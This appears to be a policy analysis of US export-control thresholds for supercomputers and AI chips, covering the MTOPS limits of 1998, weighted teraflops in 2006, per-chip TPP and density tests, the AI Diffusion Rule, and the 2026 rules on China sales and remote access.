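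GAO testified in September 1998 that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign companies, and that US manufacturers had reported no lost sales there to foreign competitors. The threshold therefore still separated unusual machines from ordinary ones when the rule began.

### How ordinary computers overtook the threshold

By August 2000, the fastest mass-market chip scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so one chip exceeded the level that Congress had set for a whole computer less than three years earlier. The administration had promised in July 1999 to review the levels every six months, and it raised them repeatedly. The table shows the Tier 3 levels in force on each date when the notice requirement or, later, the licence level changed.

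| Date | Notice required above | Licence required above (civilian buyers) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| 23 January 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS | 12,300 MTOPS |
| 14 August 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | 20,000 MTOPS |
| 26 February 2001 | 28,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 20 March 2001 | No notices | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 3 March 2002 | No notices | 190,000 MTOPS |

The licence level also stood at 28,000 MTOPS for about three months from October 2000. Officials set it slightly above 26,000 MTOPS because the industry expected eight-processor computers with that score to be widely available in early 2001. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) calls the limit a "realistic and enforceable control level".

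Congress had made the notice level slow to change by requiring the president to send it a report justifying any new level, which could take effect only 180 days later. The administration could raise the licence level without that wait. In July 1999, for example, it raised the civilian licence level to 12,300 MTOPS immediately, while the notice level stayed at 2,000 until the following January. The wait was about as long as the interval between reviews, so a new notice level was nearly out of date when it took effect. The 12,500 level, for example, took effect on 14 August 2000, eleven days after the president had announced its replacement.

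Congress shortened the wait to 60 days for reports submitted from 30 October 2000, according to the amended law in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. The next report went to Congress on 19 January 2001, according to the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002), and the notice level rose to 85,000 MTOPS on 20 March. Every computer above 85,000 already needed a licence, so the notices ended after just over three years. Officials could have kept the notice level at 28,000 and the licence level at 85,000, as they did for three weeks that spring, and continued to learn about sales of computers between the two levels.

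The threshold rose from 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in four years partly because chips got faster and partly because officials began to treat larger machines as ordinary. The administration justified the last increase partly by predicting that servers with 32 processors would soon be widely available. IT World Canada reported in 2002 that GAO had found this had not happened. Of the ten companies GAO surveyed, only Unisys had a 32-processor system using Intel's Itanium chip. Regulators who rely on industry forecasts can therefore raise a threshold too early, although waiting for sales figures risks delay.

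### Clusters of computers below the threshold

A buyer could also avoid the threshold by joining smaller computers into a cluster, in which many machines share one task over a network. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that people had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The US licence level at the time was 28,000 MTOPS.

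Twenty personal computers of 3,500 MTOPS each would have a combined score of 70,000, but each would be far below the notice level. That sum overstates what a cluster can do, because the machines lose time dividing up the work and exchanging results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, estimated that clusters of ordinary parts performed up to a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. But they were cheap, with linking adding only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the machines, and the necessary software was widely available. The laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

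Clusters had limits. Without a supplier's software, operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, though GAO noted that this would matter less in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour. Buyers still needed a single powerful machine for some problems that do not divide into parts that separate machines can solve at the same time, and for some battlefield uses that need answers too quickly for a cluster. Industry experts put the market for the most specialised of these machines at about 300 a year, few enough for officials to examine each sale.

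Adding up each buyer's purchases would have helped only a little. Manufacturers expected to make tens of thousands of the relevant chips and systems a month, so a threshold low enough to catch a cluster would also have covered ordinary office orders, and a buyer could have split an order among several dealers. Licence applications did use a narrower total. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, a buyer with a 69,000-MTOPS system wants to add 140,000 MTOPS, and the exporter must enter 209,000 on the form. This method works for one system that grows at a known site, but it misses separate computers that a buyer connects later. Linked data centres raise a similar problem for limits on AI computing power.

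### Criticism of MTOPS and of the alternatives

By 2000, government and industry experts had told GAO that the unit, MTOPS, needed replacing. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not measure how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. Specialists who met in December 1997 had found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS score by a factor of two. They still considered MTOPS adequate for single processors, but by 2000 representatives of three computer companies were calling it archaic.

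GAO collected twelve ideas for improving the controls, and most of them did not deal with clusters either. The simplest was to count processors and require a licence for computers with, say, eight or more. Officials would not have to change that number whenever chips became faster, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Another idea was to tie the threshold to a published ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that it would rise automatically. A third was to score each machine at its maximum capacity. Under the existing rule, a computer with four processor slots and only one processor counted as a one-processor machine, even though the buyer could fill the other slots after delivery.

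GAO also criticised how the administration justified each increase. The law required the president to report on all potential military uses of computers at the new level. The August 2000 report covered 22 uses, although a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The Defense Department later argued that a complete list was impractical because military uses were so numerous and varied and computers changed so quickly. That may be so, but without some such assessment, officials are setting the threshold by what manufacturers can sell rather than by how dangerous the computers would be in the wrong hands.

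### The change to weighted teraflops in 2006

On 24 April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point calculations per second. The new formula counts only high-precision calculations, which scientific simulations need. MTOPS had also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then perform very quickly for video and sound. According to the Federal Register, MTOPS overstated the scientific computing power of these processors by as much as a factor of two.

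The formula then multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for other types. Officials based these weights on how the two kinds of machine performed in tests and real applications. The new licence level for Tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector computer reached at about 0.83 teraflops and a computer built from ordinary processors reached at 2.5. The change therefore concentrated the controls on specialised machines and largely removed them from clusters of ordinary ones. Officials acknowledged that China already had such clusters, some of them among the 500 fastest computers in the world.

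The new level was also much looser. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that only one of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for countries of concern since 2002 would still have needed a licence. The Defense Department replied that computers last three to six years and that many of the 29 were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer too old for the US government could still be useful to another country's military. GAO also could not verify how officials had arrived at 0.75, because they had not documented the steps.

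The new unit corrected the bias towards cheap processors, but a fixed limit in any unit of speed still goes out of date. An H100 performs up to 67 trillion high-precision operations a second. Even with the lower weight, a single chip would score about 20 weighted teraflops, roughly 27 times the 2006 limit for an entire computer.

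## AI chips: thresholds on the performance of a single chip

The computer rules of 1998 and 2006 were based on the performance of whole computers. In October 2022 the United States began to control AI chips based on the performance of each chip. An exporter needs a licence to send China even one chip that reaches the threshold, but can send any number of chips just below it unless another control applies. These rules mostly require licences, although an exception created in 2023 let exporters send some chips after giving advance notice.

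### The 2022 test and the A800 and H800

Under the first version of the test, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. Its processing score, calculated in nearly the same way as TPP, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

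The speed of the connections between chips matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips lose time exchanging results, and they lose more when the connections are slow.

Nvidia had to lower only one of the two figures to keep selling to China, and it chose connection speed. The A800, which it introduced in November 2022, was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, which followed in 2023, was an H100 with the same change. The table compares these chips with two later ones, the H20 and the H200. Performance density, which became part of the test in 2023, is TPP per square millimetre of silicon.

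| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence but not the A100, even though the H800 had more than three times the processing power. The H800's slower links between chips were a handicap, but engineers could work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software designed to reduce the time chips spent waiting for one another.

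US officials had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped connection speed from the test, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800.

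### Performance density and the 2023 test

Without connection speed, a threshold on TPP alone would have left another way round the controls. A manufacturer could make smaller chips, each below 4,800, and a buyer could link more of them together. The bureau therefore added performance density, which it defines as

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes every logic die made with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the silicon's surface instead of lying flat. Practically all advanced processors use these transistors. Memory dies do not count. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

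Dividing a chip into smaller ones leaves its density unchanged. Suppose a manufacturer replaces an 800-square-millimetre chip that has a TPP of 8,000 with four chips a quarter of the size. Each has a TPP of 2,000, well below 4,800, but the density of each is still 10. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls into one of two categories if it meets any of these combinations:

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
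|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper (3A090.a) |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Upper (3A090.a) |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lower (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lower (3A090.b) |

The four small chips all belong in the upper category. If the manufacturer had divided the original into six, each chip would have had a TPP of about 1,333 and escaped the controls, because the rule exempts chips below 1,600 whatever their performance density. Without a minimum TPP, the rule would have covered the small processors in ordinary electronics.

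A designer can also lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but this is expensive. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres to bring its density below 1.6. Standard manufacturing equipment can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres, so the designer would have to combine at least two large dies in one package.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their performance density. The exemption keeps most gaming hardware out of the controls, but two chips with identical performance can have different legal status because of how the manufacturer markets them.

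The 2023 rule applied to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to a wider group that included much of the Middle East and Central Asia. By default, officials would refuse licences for the embargoed countries and grant them for most buyers in the wider group. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in an embargoed country or Macau needed a licence wherever they were located, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

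### The H20 and other designs just below the lines

Nvidia responded with another set of chips for China. Each of the four below had a figure slightly under one of the new thresholds.

| Chip | Relevant figure | Threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D, a gaming card | TPP of about 4,708 | 4,800 | 1.9% |
| H20 | TPP of 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of about 3.14 | 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | TPP of 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |

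The H20 was the most important of these for AI. Nvidia cut its processing power to 15 per cent of the H100's but kept the H100's full connection speed and gave it faster memory. The H800, by contrast, had full processing power but a slower connection. In both cases Nvidia reduced what the rule in force at the time measured and kept the chip's other capabilities strong.

Fast memory is especially useful for running a finished model. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce text slightly faster than the H100, which has almost seven times its TPP. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because it can then use each reading for many calculations.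 It is also much better for training, which depends more on processing power.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. This extended the controls to the features that Nvidia had left strong, about a year after the H20 went on sale. In July officials said they would grant the licences.

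### Notice under License Exception Notified Advanced Computing

The 2023 rule also created the notice requirement mentioned in the opening section, as part of License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). A licence exception lets an exporter send a controlled item without applying for a licence. NAC covered data-centre chips in the lower category and gaming or other non-data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The most powerful data-centre chips were not eligible. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,285, was eligible. The H20 and the RTX 4090 D needed no notice because they were below the thresholds.

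An exporter sending an eligible chip to Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country had to have a written purchase order and notify the bureau through its online licensing system. Companies sending the chips on from a third country had the same duty. The notice was due before the first shipment, and officials from several departments then had 25 calendar days to review it. On the twenty-fifth day, the system issued either a confirmation number to enter in the export declaration or a message that the exporter could not use the exception. The exception did not cover military buyers or uses.

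The type of chip triggered the notice. As with sarin, there was no minimum quantity, so the rule needed no counting period. Notice of the first shipment covered every later shipment under the same purchase order, which reduced paperwork for large orders delivered over many months.

After delivery, a Chinese buyer could pass the chips to another company in China without anyone notifying the bureau, although the ban on military users still applied. Officials learned from the notice who was buying the chips, but they might not know who had them a year later. This is less of a problem with a zero-threshold rule for sarin, because a recipient must account for its stock and few others have any lawful use for sarin.

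NAC gave officials more time than the ten days they had under the 1998 computer rule. They could refuse an export, so NAC was in effect a licence requirement, but exporters began from a better position than applicants for an ordinary licence. Officials normally presumed that they would deny a licence for China, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security said the purpose of a NAC notice was to let officials assess the risk of these less powerful chips.

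The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 revised the NAC exception, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, but the Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally repealed most of it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal removed several licence exceptions in the 2025 rule. NAC is older than that rule, so the repeal probably returned it to an earlier form instead of abolishing it. An exporter would need to check the amended regulations before relying on it.

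### The January 2026 rule for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD could sell its competing MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

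These limits closely match the specifications of existing chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so Chinese companies could now apply to buy a chip with almost seven times the processing power of the H20, which had needed a special licence only months earlier.

The bureau included memory bandwidth this time and defined it broadly. A manufacturer must count every connection between the chip and its working memory, wherever the memory is. It may exclude memory that the chip reaches through its links to other devices, but only if it counts that traffic as connection speed. The manufacturer must report connection speed to the bureau, but the rule does not limit it, so a designer could in principle lower the chip's counted memory bandwidth by moving some memory traffic onto those links.

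A designer would gain little by making a new chip just below 21,000, because the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was published. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this excludes models designed only for export. Nvidia therefore could not repeat what it did with the A800, H800 and H20.

#### The cap on volume

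Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there. This cap applies in addition to the licence requirement. The count runs from the date the chip first went on sale to American customers to the date of the application. The regulation measures both amounts in total TPP, which gives the same result as counting chips for a single model with fixed specifications.

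Suppose American customers have received 400,000 units of a chip and Chinese customers 150,000. China's limit is half the American total, or 200,000, so an exporter could apply to send 50,000 more. To send 80,000, it would have to wait until shipments to American customers reached 460,000. Dividing the order would not help, because earlier shipments still count toward the limit.

This kind of cap adjusts to the market without new rules, but it is not based on how much computing power would be dangerous. Strong American demand raises the amount that China can receive. The cap also applies to each product separately, so a Chinese company that wanted more chips than the H200 cap allowed could try to buy MI325Xs as well.

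The cap is half of a chip's American sales, so a chip designed for China alone would have a cap of zero. This gives companies a second reason not to design such chips. How to apply the cap may be less clear when several companies sell the same chip. If Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to a server maker that then sells them to American data centres, both companies could try to count those chips in their applications. Officials would need to make sure that each chip counted only once.

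#### Testing and other conditions

Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications. It may test a sample from each batch, and it cannot have a financial stake in any company involved in the sale. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. The exporter must list any remote users in China and seven other countries, and describe how the buyer will keep out military users and other users whom US rules prohibit.

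The testing must take place in the United States, and the new policy covers only exports from there. Most of these chips come from factories abroad, so Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that companies must import them before sending them to China. On 14 January the White House announced a 25 per cent tariff on chips within two narrow bands:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second
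- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second

The H200 falls into the first band and the MI325X into the second. Chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff mainly affects chips bound for China. The bands are narrow enough to exclude even the H100, whose memory is too slow for the first.

#### Developments since January

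The bureau expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each one closely. It was less certain whether companies could meet the conditions. John Molenaar, chair of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department on 14 January that a global memory shortage could make it hard to show that exports would not affect American supply. That month, another House committee approved a bill that would require the department to notify Congress 30 days before granting a licence for these chips.

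In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that companies with Chinese headquarters or parents still needed a licence when they were outside China. Exporters had asked about this because the unenforced 2025 rule had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). The new policy does not help these companies, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Singapore that orders H200s still faces a presumption of refusal, although the same company might get a licence for a site in China.

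The case-by-case policy for China appears to remain in force, since the summary of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists no change to it. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the bureau considered likely routes for diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

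### Checking a chip and replacing it with weaker ones

The main advantage of a per-chip threshold is that an exporter can apply it without knowing about the buyer's other purchases. For most well-known chips, the exporter needs only the product sheet and the size of the die. The 2023 rule requires the exporter to put the chip's category on the commercial invoice, so a customs officer can compare it with the model number on the box. Exporters can't avoid the control by splitting a shipment, because it applies even to a single chip above the threshold.

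A product sheet is less helpful for an unpublished custom design, and the factory that makes the chip may not know its TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore told factories to treat certain orders as suspect if the finished product would have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, both of which a factory can observe during production. Later rules made factories presume that many advanced chips belonged in the upper category unless they had evidence otherwise, and the November 2026 rule reduced the ways to overcome that presumption.

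Manufacturers can also sell the same silicon at different speeds, as Nvidia did with the A100 and A800, so a chip's appearance does not prove its performance. The laboratory tests in the 2026 rule check performance for approved sales to China. Testing every chip below the threshold would be much more work, because those chips may need no licence and officials may never hear about the sale.

The threshold's biggest weakness is that a buyer can replace a few strong chips with many weaker ones. About 6,700 H20s have the same combined TPP as 1,000 H100s. Until April 2025, Nvidia could have sold that many H20s to one Chinese company without a licence or notice under the chip rules.

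A group of H20s large enough to replace a group of H100s would use nearly four times as much electricity at full power, although each H20 draws only up to 400 watts and each H100 up to 700. The larger group would also need more buildings, cables and network switches, and would lose some processing power as the chips waited for one another. A per-chip threshold is therefore useful for slowing a buyer down. These requirements are much less of an obstacle for running models, where the H20's fast memory compensates for its low TPP, or for a government that is willing to pay.

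Lowering the threshold would make substitution more expensive, but it would also bring more ordinary chips under control. Manufacturers can also design new chips to fall below each new threshold, as they did with the four chips of 2023 and 2024. The 2026 rule avoids this by accepting only models already on sale, but the bureau will have to revise its list of eligible chips or its limits to keep the policy up to date with the market.

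In 2023 the bureau asked companies for technical ways to keep large numbers of chips from being combined to train one large model. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data quickly with one another but could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte a second outside the group, 1/900 of the speed of an H100's links. Such a limit would make it very hard to train one model on thousands of chips, and officials could then exempt the product from the per-chip controls. The limit would do less to stop a buyer from running many separate copies of a model, one in each group, because the copies would have little need to communicate.

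## AI chips: thresholds on total computing power

A limit on total computing power applies to the combined performance of the chips that a buyer or country receives. The United States has written two such rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how much computing power most of the world could obtain, but the government never enforced it. The second rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for chips for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Both are mainly licence rules, but each also requires exporters to report some shipments.

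### The Diffusion Rule's totals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send chips in the upper category of the 2023 controls, such as the H100, to any country, but exempted many sales depending on the buyer and the amount. Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could obtain any number of chips in those places without a licence. Licence applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of refusal. Buyers elsewhere could obtain a small amount each year without a licence, and larger orders counted towards a limit for their country.

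The table converts the rule's main totals into H100s and Rubin chips, Nvidia's data-centre model for 2026. Nvidia rates Rubin at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training, which gives a TPP of 35,000 × 4 = 140,000, nearly nine times the H100's. Nvidia also advertises a rate of 50,000 trillion for running finished models. If officials used that rate, the TPP would be 200,000 and the figures in the last column would be 30 per cent lower.

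| Purpose of the threshold | TPP | H100s | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of a single shipment | 3.2 million | 200 | 23 |
| Yearly allowance per ultimate consignee without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 190 |
| Certificate sent to BIS for buyers in partner countries | 253 million | 16,000 | 1,800 |
| Allocation per country for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 5,600 |

BIS described the yearly allowance as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. The same rule controlled AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,700 H100s would take 4.7 years to do that many calculations, 16,000 would take six months, and 50,000 would take about two months. The allowance was therefore too small to train a model of that size, but a country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have done so.

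### Who had to keep the running total

The allowance of 26.9 million TPP covered everything one ultimate consignee received under this exception from all exporters in a calendar year. The regulation defined the ultimate consignee as the parent company that ultimately owned the chips, so a group could not claim a separate allowance for each subsidiary. A looser rule let owners based in partner countries count chips against the allowance of whichever company would operate them. A Japanese owner could therefore have placed 1,700 H100s with each of ten foreign operators without using its own allowance.

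An exporter knew only its own sales, so the buyer had to track the total. Before shipping, the exporter had to get a signed certificate stating that the buyer had not already received 26.9 million TPP that year. The exporter had 30 days after the shipment to send BIS a copy. The buyer also had to email BIS as soon as a delivery used up its allowance.

The certificate was a weak check. A buyer that had received 26 million TPP could truthfully sign it and then order another 5 million. BIS's explanation of the rule indicates that the buyer should also confirm that the new order would not take it over the limit, but the regulation itself left this out. A buyer could also place orders with two exporters on the same day. Each exporter would see a true certificate, and the second to ship might unknowingly break the limit. BIS could have prevented this by keeping a running total and issuing a confirmation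 number for each order, as it already did for chips sold under License Exception NAC.

The certificate did not have to state how much the buyer had received, so BIS would have needed other records to check the amount. One possible source was US export declarations. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025) announced a new code for these declarations, C75, which officials could have used to find shipments made under the exception. But the declarations cover goods leaving the United States, and many AI chips go straight from Asian factories to foreign customers.

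The exception also required exporters to notify BIS by email before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to a summary on JD Supra. The regulation set no minimum notice period, so an email sent an hour before departure would have been enough. The threshold applied to each shipment separately, so an exporter could have sent one buyer eight lots of 190 H100s, or 24 million TPP in all, without notifying BIS in advance.

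The allowance restarted each January, with no limit on how much a buyer could accumulate over several years. By the end of 2027 a company could have held 5,100 H100s, enough to do 10²⁶ calculations in about 19 months at the speed assumed above.

For weaker chips going to China, the Diffusion Rule would have required exporters to add two things to their Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) notices: the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the buyer's finished cluster, and every approval for that buyer in the previous 12 months. Officials could then have judged a modest order as part of a larger purchase, although exporters would have depended on the buyer for much of the information.

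### Why distributors could not use the allowance

Exporters could use the yearly allowance only for direct sales to the final owner. BIS's explanation of the exception gives no reason for excluding distributors, but including them would have made the totals very difficult to track. Suppose an exporter sent 1,000 H100s to a distributor in Brazil that planned to resell them to twenty companies over the following year. The exporter could not collect certificates from customers the distributor had not yet found. If it counted the distributor as the final owner instead, the chips would not count toward the twenty companies' totals.

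The distributor's sales would also have been transfers within Brazil, which the exception did not allow. Freight companies and other intermediaries could still handle a shipment, because the exporter knew who the final owner would be.

This restriction probably made the exception least useful to the smallest buyers. A university that wants eight chips may normally order them from a local reseller, but to use the exception it would have had to find an exporter willing to sell to it directly. Otherwise the sale would have needed a licence despite being far below the limit.

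Under a separate exception, chips sent to manufacturers and warehouses did not count towards a country's allocation. Without it, a country that assembled servers for export could have used up its allocation on chips that soon left again. To use the exception, exporters needed a system for recording how many controlled items entered and left each site, with updates at least every six months.

### The certificate for large buyers in partner countries

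Before receiving its first shipment, a buyer in a partner country had to sign a one-time certificate. In it, the buyer promised to get permission before passing the chips to companies based outside the partner group or renting them to such companies for training the largest models. The exporter had to send this certificate to BIS only if the buyer's cumulative total reached 253 million TPP.

The regulation did not give a counting period for that total. It also required the exporter to submit the certificate before the first shipment. That works for a buyer that orders 16,000 H100s at once, but if a buyer starts with 1,000 and gradually expands, the deadline will have passed by the time it reaches the threshold. A sensible official would presumably have accepted the certificate before the shipment that took the buyer over 253 million, but the text did not provide for this.

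BIS learned from the certificate which companies were building on a large scale. Later shipments did not need a new certificate, so it would not have shown how large those companies became.

### The allocation for each country

The limit of 790 million TPP was a quota. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached the limit, and then follow a policy of denial. It could double the limit for a country whose government gave satisfactory security assurances. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the limit, and other chips would stop counting if they failed, were moved elsewhere or were resold.

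BIS would have kept this total itself, using the purchase orders that companies had to attach to their licence applications. This requirement would have stopped companies from reserving part of a country's allocation for chips they might never buy. Licences normally lasted one year, so an abandoned purchase could not have tied up the allocation for long. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set up a public dashboard for each country's total, last updated on 15 January 2025, the day the rule was published.

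BIS's tally covered only licensed chips, so it would have left out sales under the yearly allowance. Thirty companies that each used their full allowance could have brought 807 million TPP into a country in one year, more than its three-year allocation, without adding anything to the tally.

The default allocation was the same for every country outside the partner and embargoed groups, so India and Malta would each have received 50,000 H100-equivalents. A uniform figure is easy to administer and limits how large a cluster any one country can build, but it does not reflect how many people or businesses need the chips.

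### The case for the rule and the objections to it

BIS argued that advanced AI models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Developers needed large clusters to train these models, so BIS wanted to control where companies built the clusters while letting smaller orders continue. Its earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from China. BIS added the new totals to control large numbers of chips going to other countries, partly because Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

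The limits were also meant to encourage companies to improve their security. A company that met BIS's requirements for guarding its data centres could become a "validated end user" and receive a much larger allocation, separate from the country total.

Chip makers objected strongly. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, called the rule "poorly calibrated" in its comments to the government (SIA (2025)). It disputed BIS's claim that the rule would not affect most AI technology. It pointed out that the country quotas applied regardless of use or cluster size and covered consumer products and older chips.

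The point about cluster size is persuasive for medium-sized buyers. The yearly allowance kept small orders out of the country total, but 50,000 H100s licensed to 20 unrelated companies, at 2,500 each, would have used as much of the allocation as 50,000 in one training cluster, even though only the single cluster resembled the danger BIS had described. SIA was also right about older chips, since Nvidia's A100 still met the threshold. Its complaint about consumer products was weaker, because another licence exception let exporters send gaming cards and other chips not meant for data centres to most countries.

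Allied governments also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The likely reason is that the list of partner countries included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, therefore faced the same country limit as states with no defence ties to the United States. The rule also divided members of the EU's single market into two groups, although companies could otherwise move chips mostly freely between them.

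Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, keeping the exception for manufacturers and warehouses. In the intervening 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, especially the parts that restated earlier guidance. Because the administration did not enforce the rule, there is no experience to show whether buyers would have kept accurate totals or whether the country limits would have slowed anyone down.

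### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Diffusion Rule mainly counted chips by owner or country, whereas the rule that replaced it counts computing power by who uses it. For years a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy, because BIS did not consider remote access an export. BIS took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule. A Chinese developer could, for example, train a model on H100s in Malaysia. In announcing the new rule, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the existing restrictions.

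The rule uses the term "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", as in earlier rules, following a presidential order that changed the government's terminology. The new term does not limit the controls to superhuman systems.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or have a parent company there. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 86 Rubin chips. Only the computing power supplied to these companies counts towards the threshold, so a site with 50,000 H100s is below it if they use 500 of them.

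The rule is meant to deny Chinese companies enough computing power to train or run advanced models. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ calculations, so the threshold looks very low if the concern is training on that scale. It makes more sense if the concern is smaller projects. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for its V3 model, with a combined TPP of 32.4 million. A company limited to 12 million could do the same calculations in a little under three times as long, if its chips worked as efficiently. It could also use the chips to run a finished model for many customers.

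TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much capacity customers can use at once, not how long they use it. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s for a year would stay below the threshold of 12 million TPP and receive 273,750 chip-days of computing, while one that rented 2,000 for a week would exceed it and receive only 14,000. A limit on total chip-hours would track the amount of training more closely, but operators would have to meter and report every customer's use.

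It is less clear whether an operator must add its Chinese customers together. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 7 million TPP at the same site, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but their combined 14 million does. A cautious operator would combine its customers' totals until BIS says otherwise.

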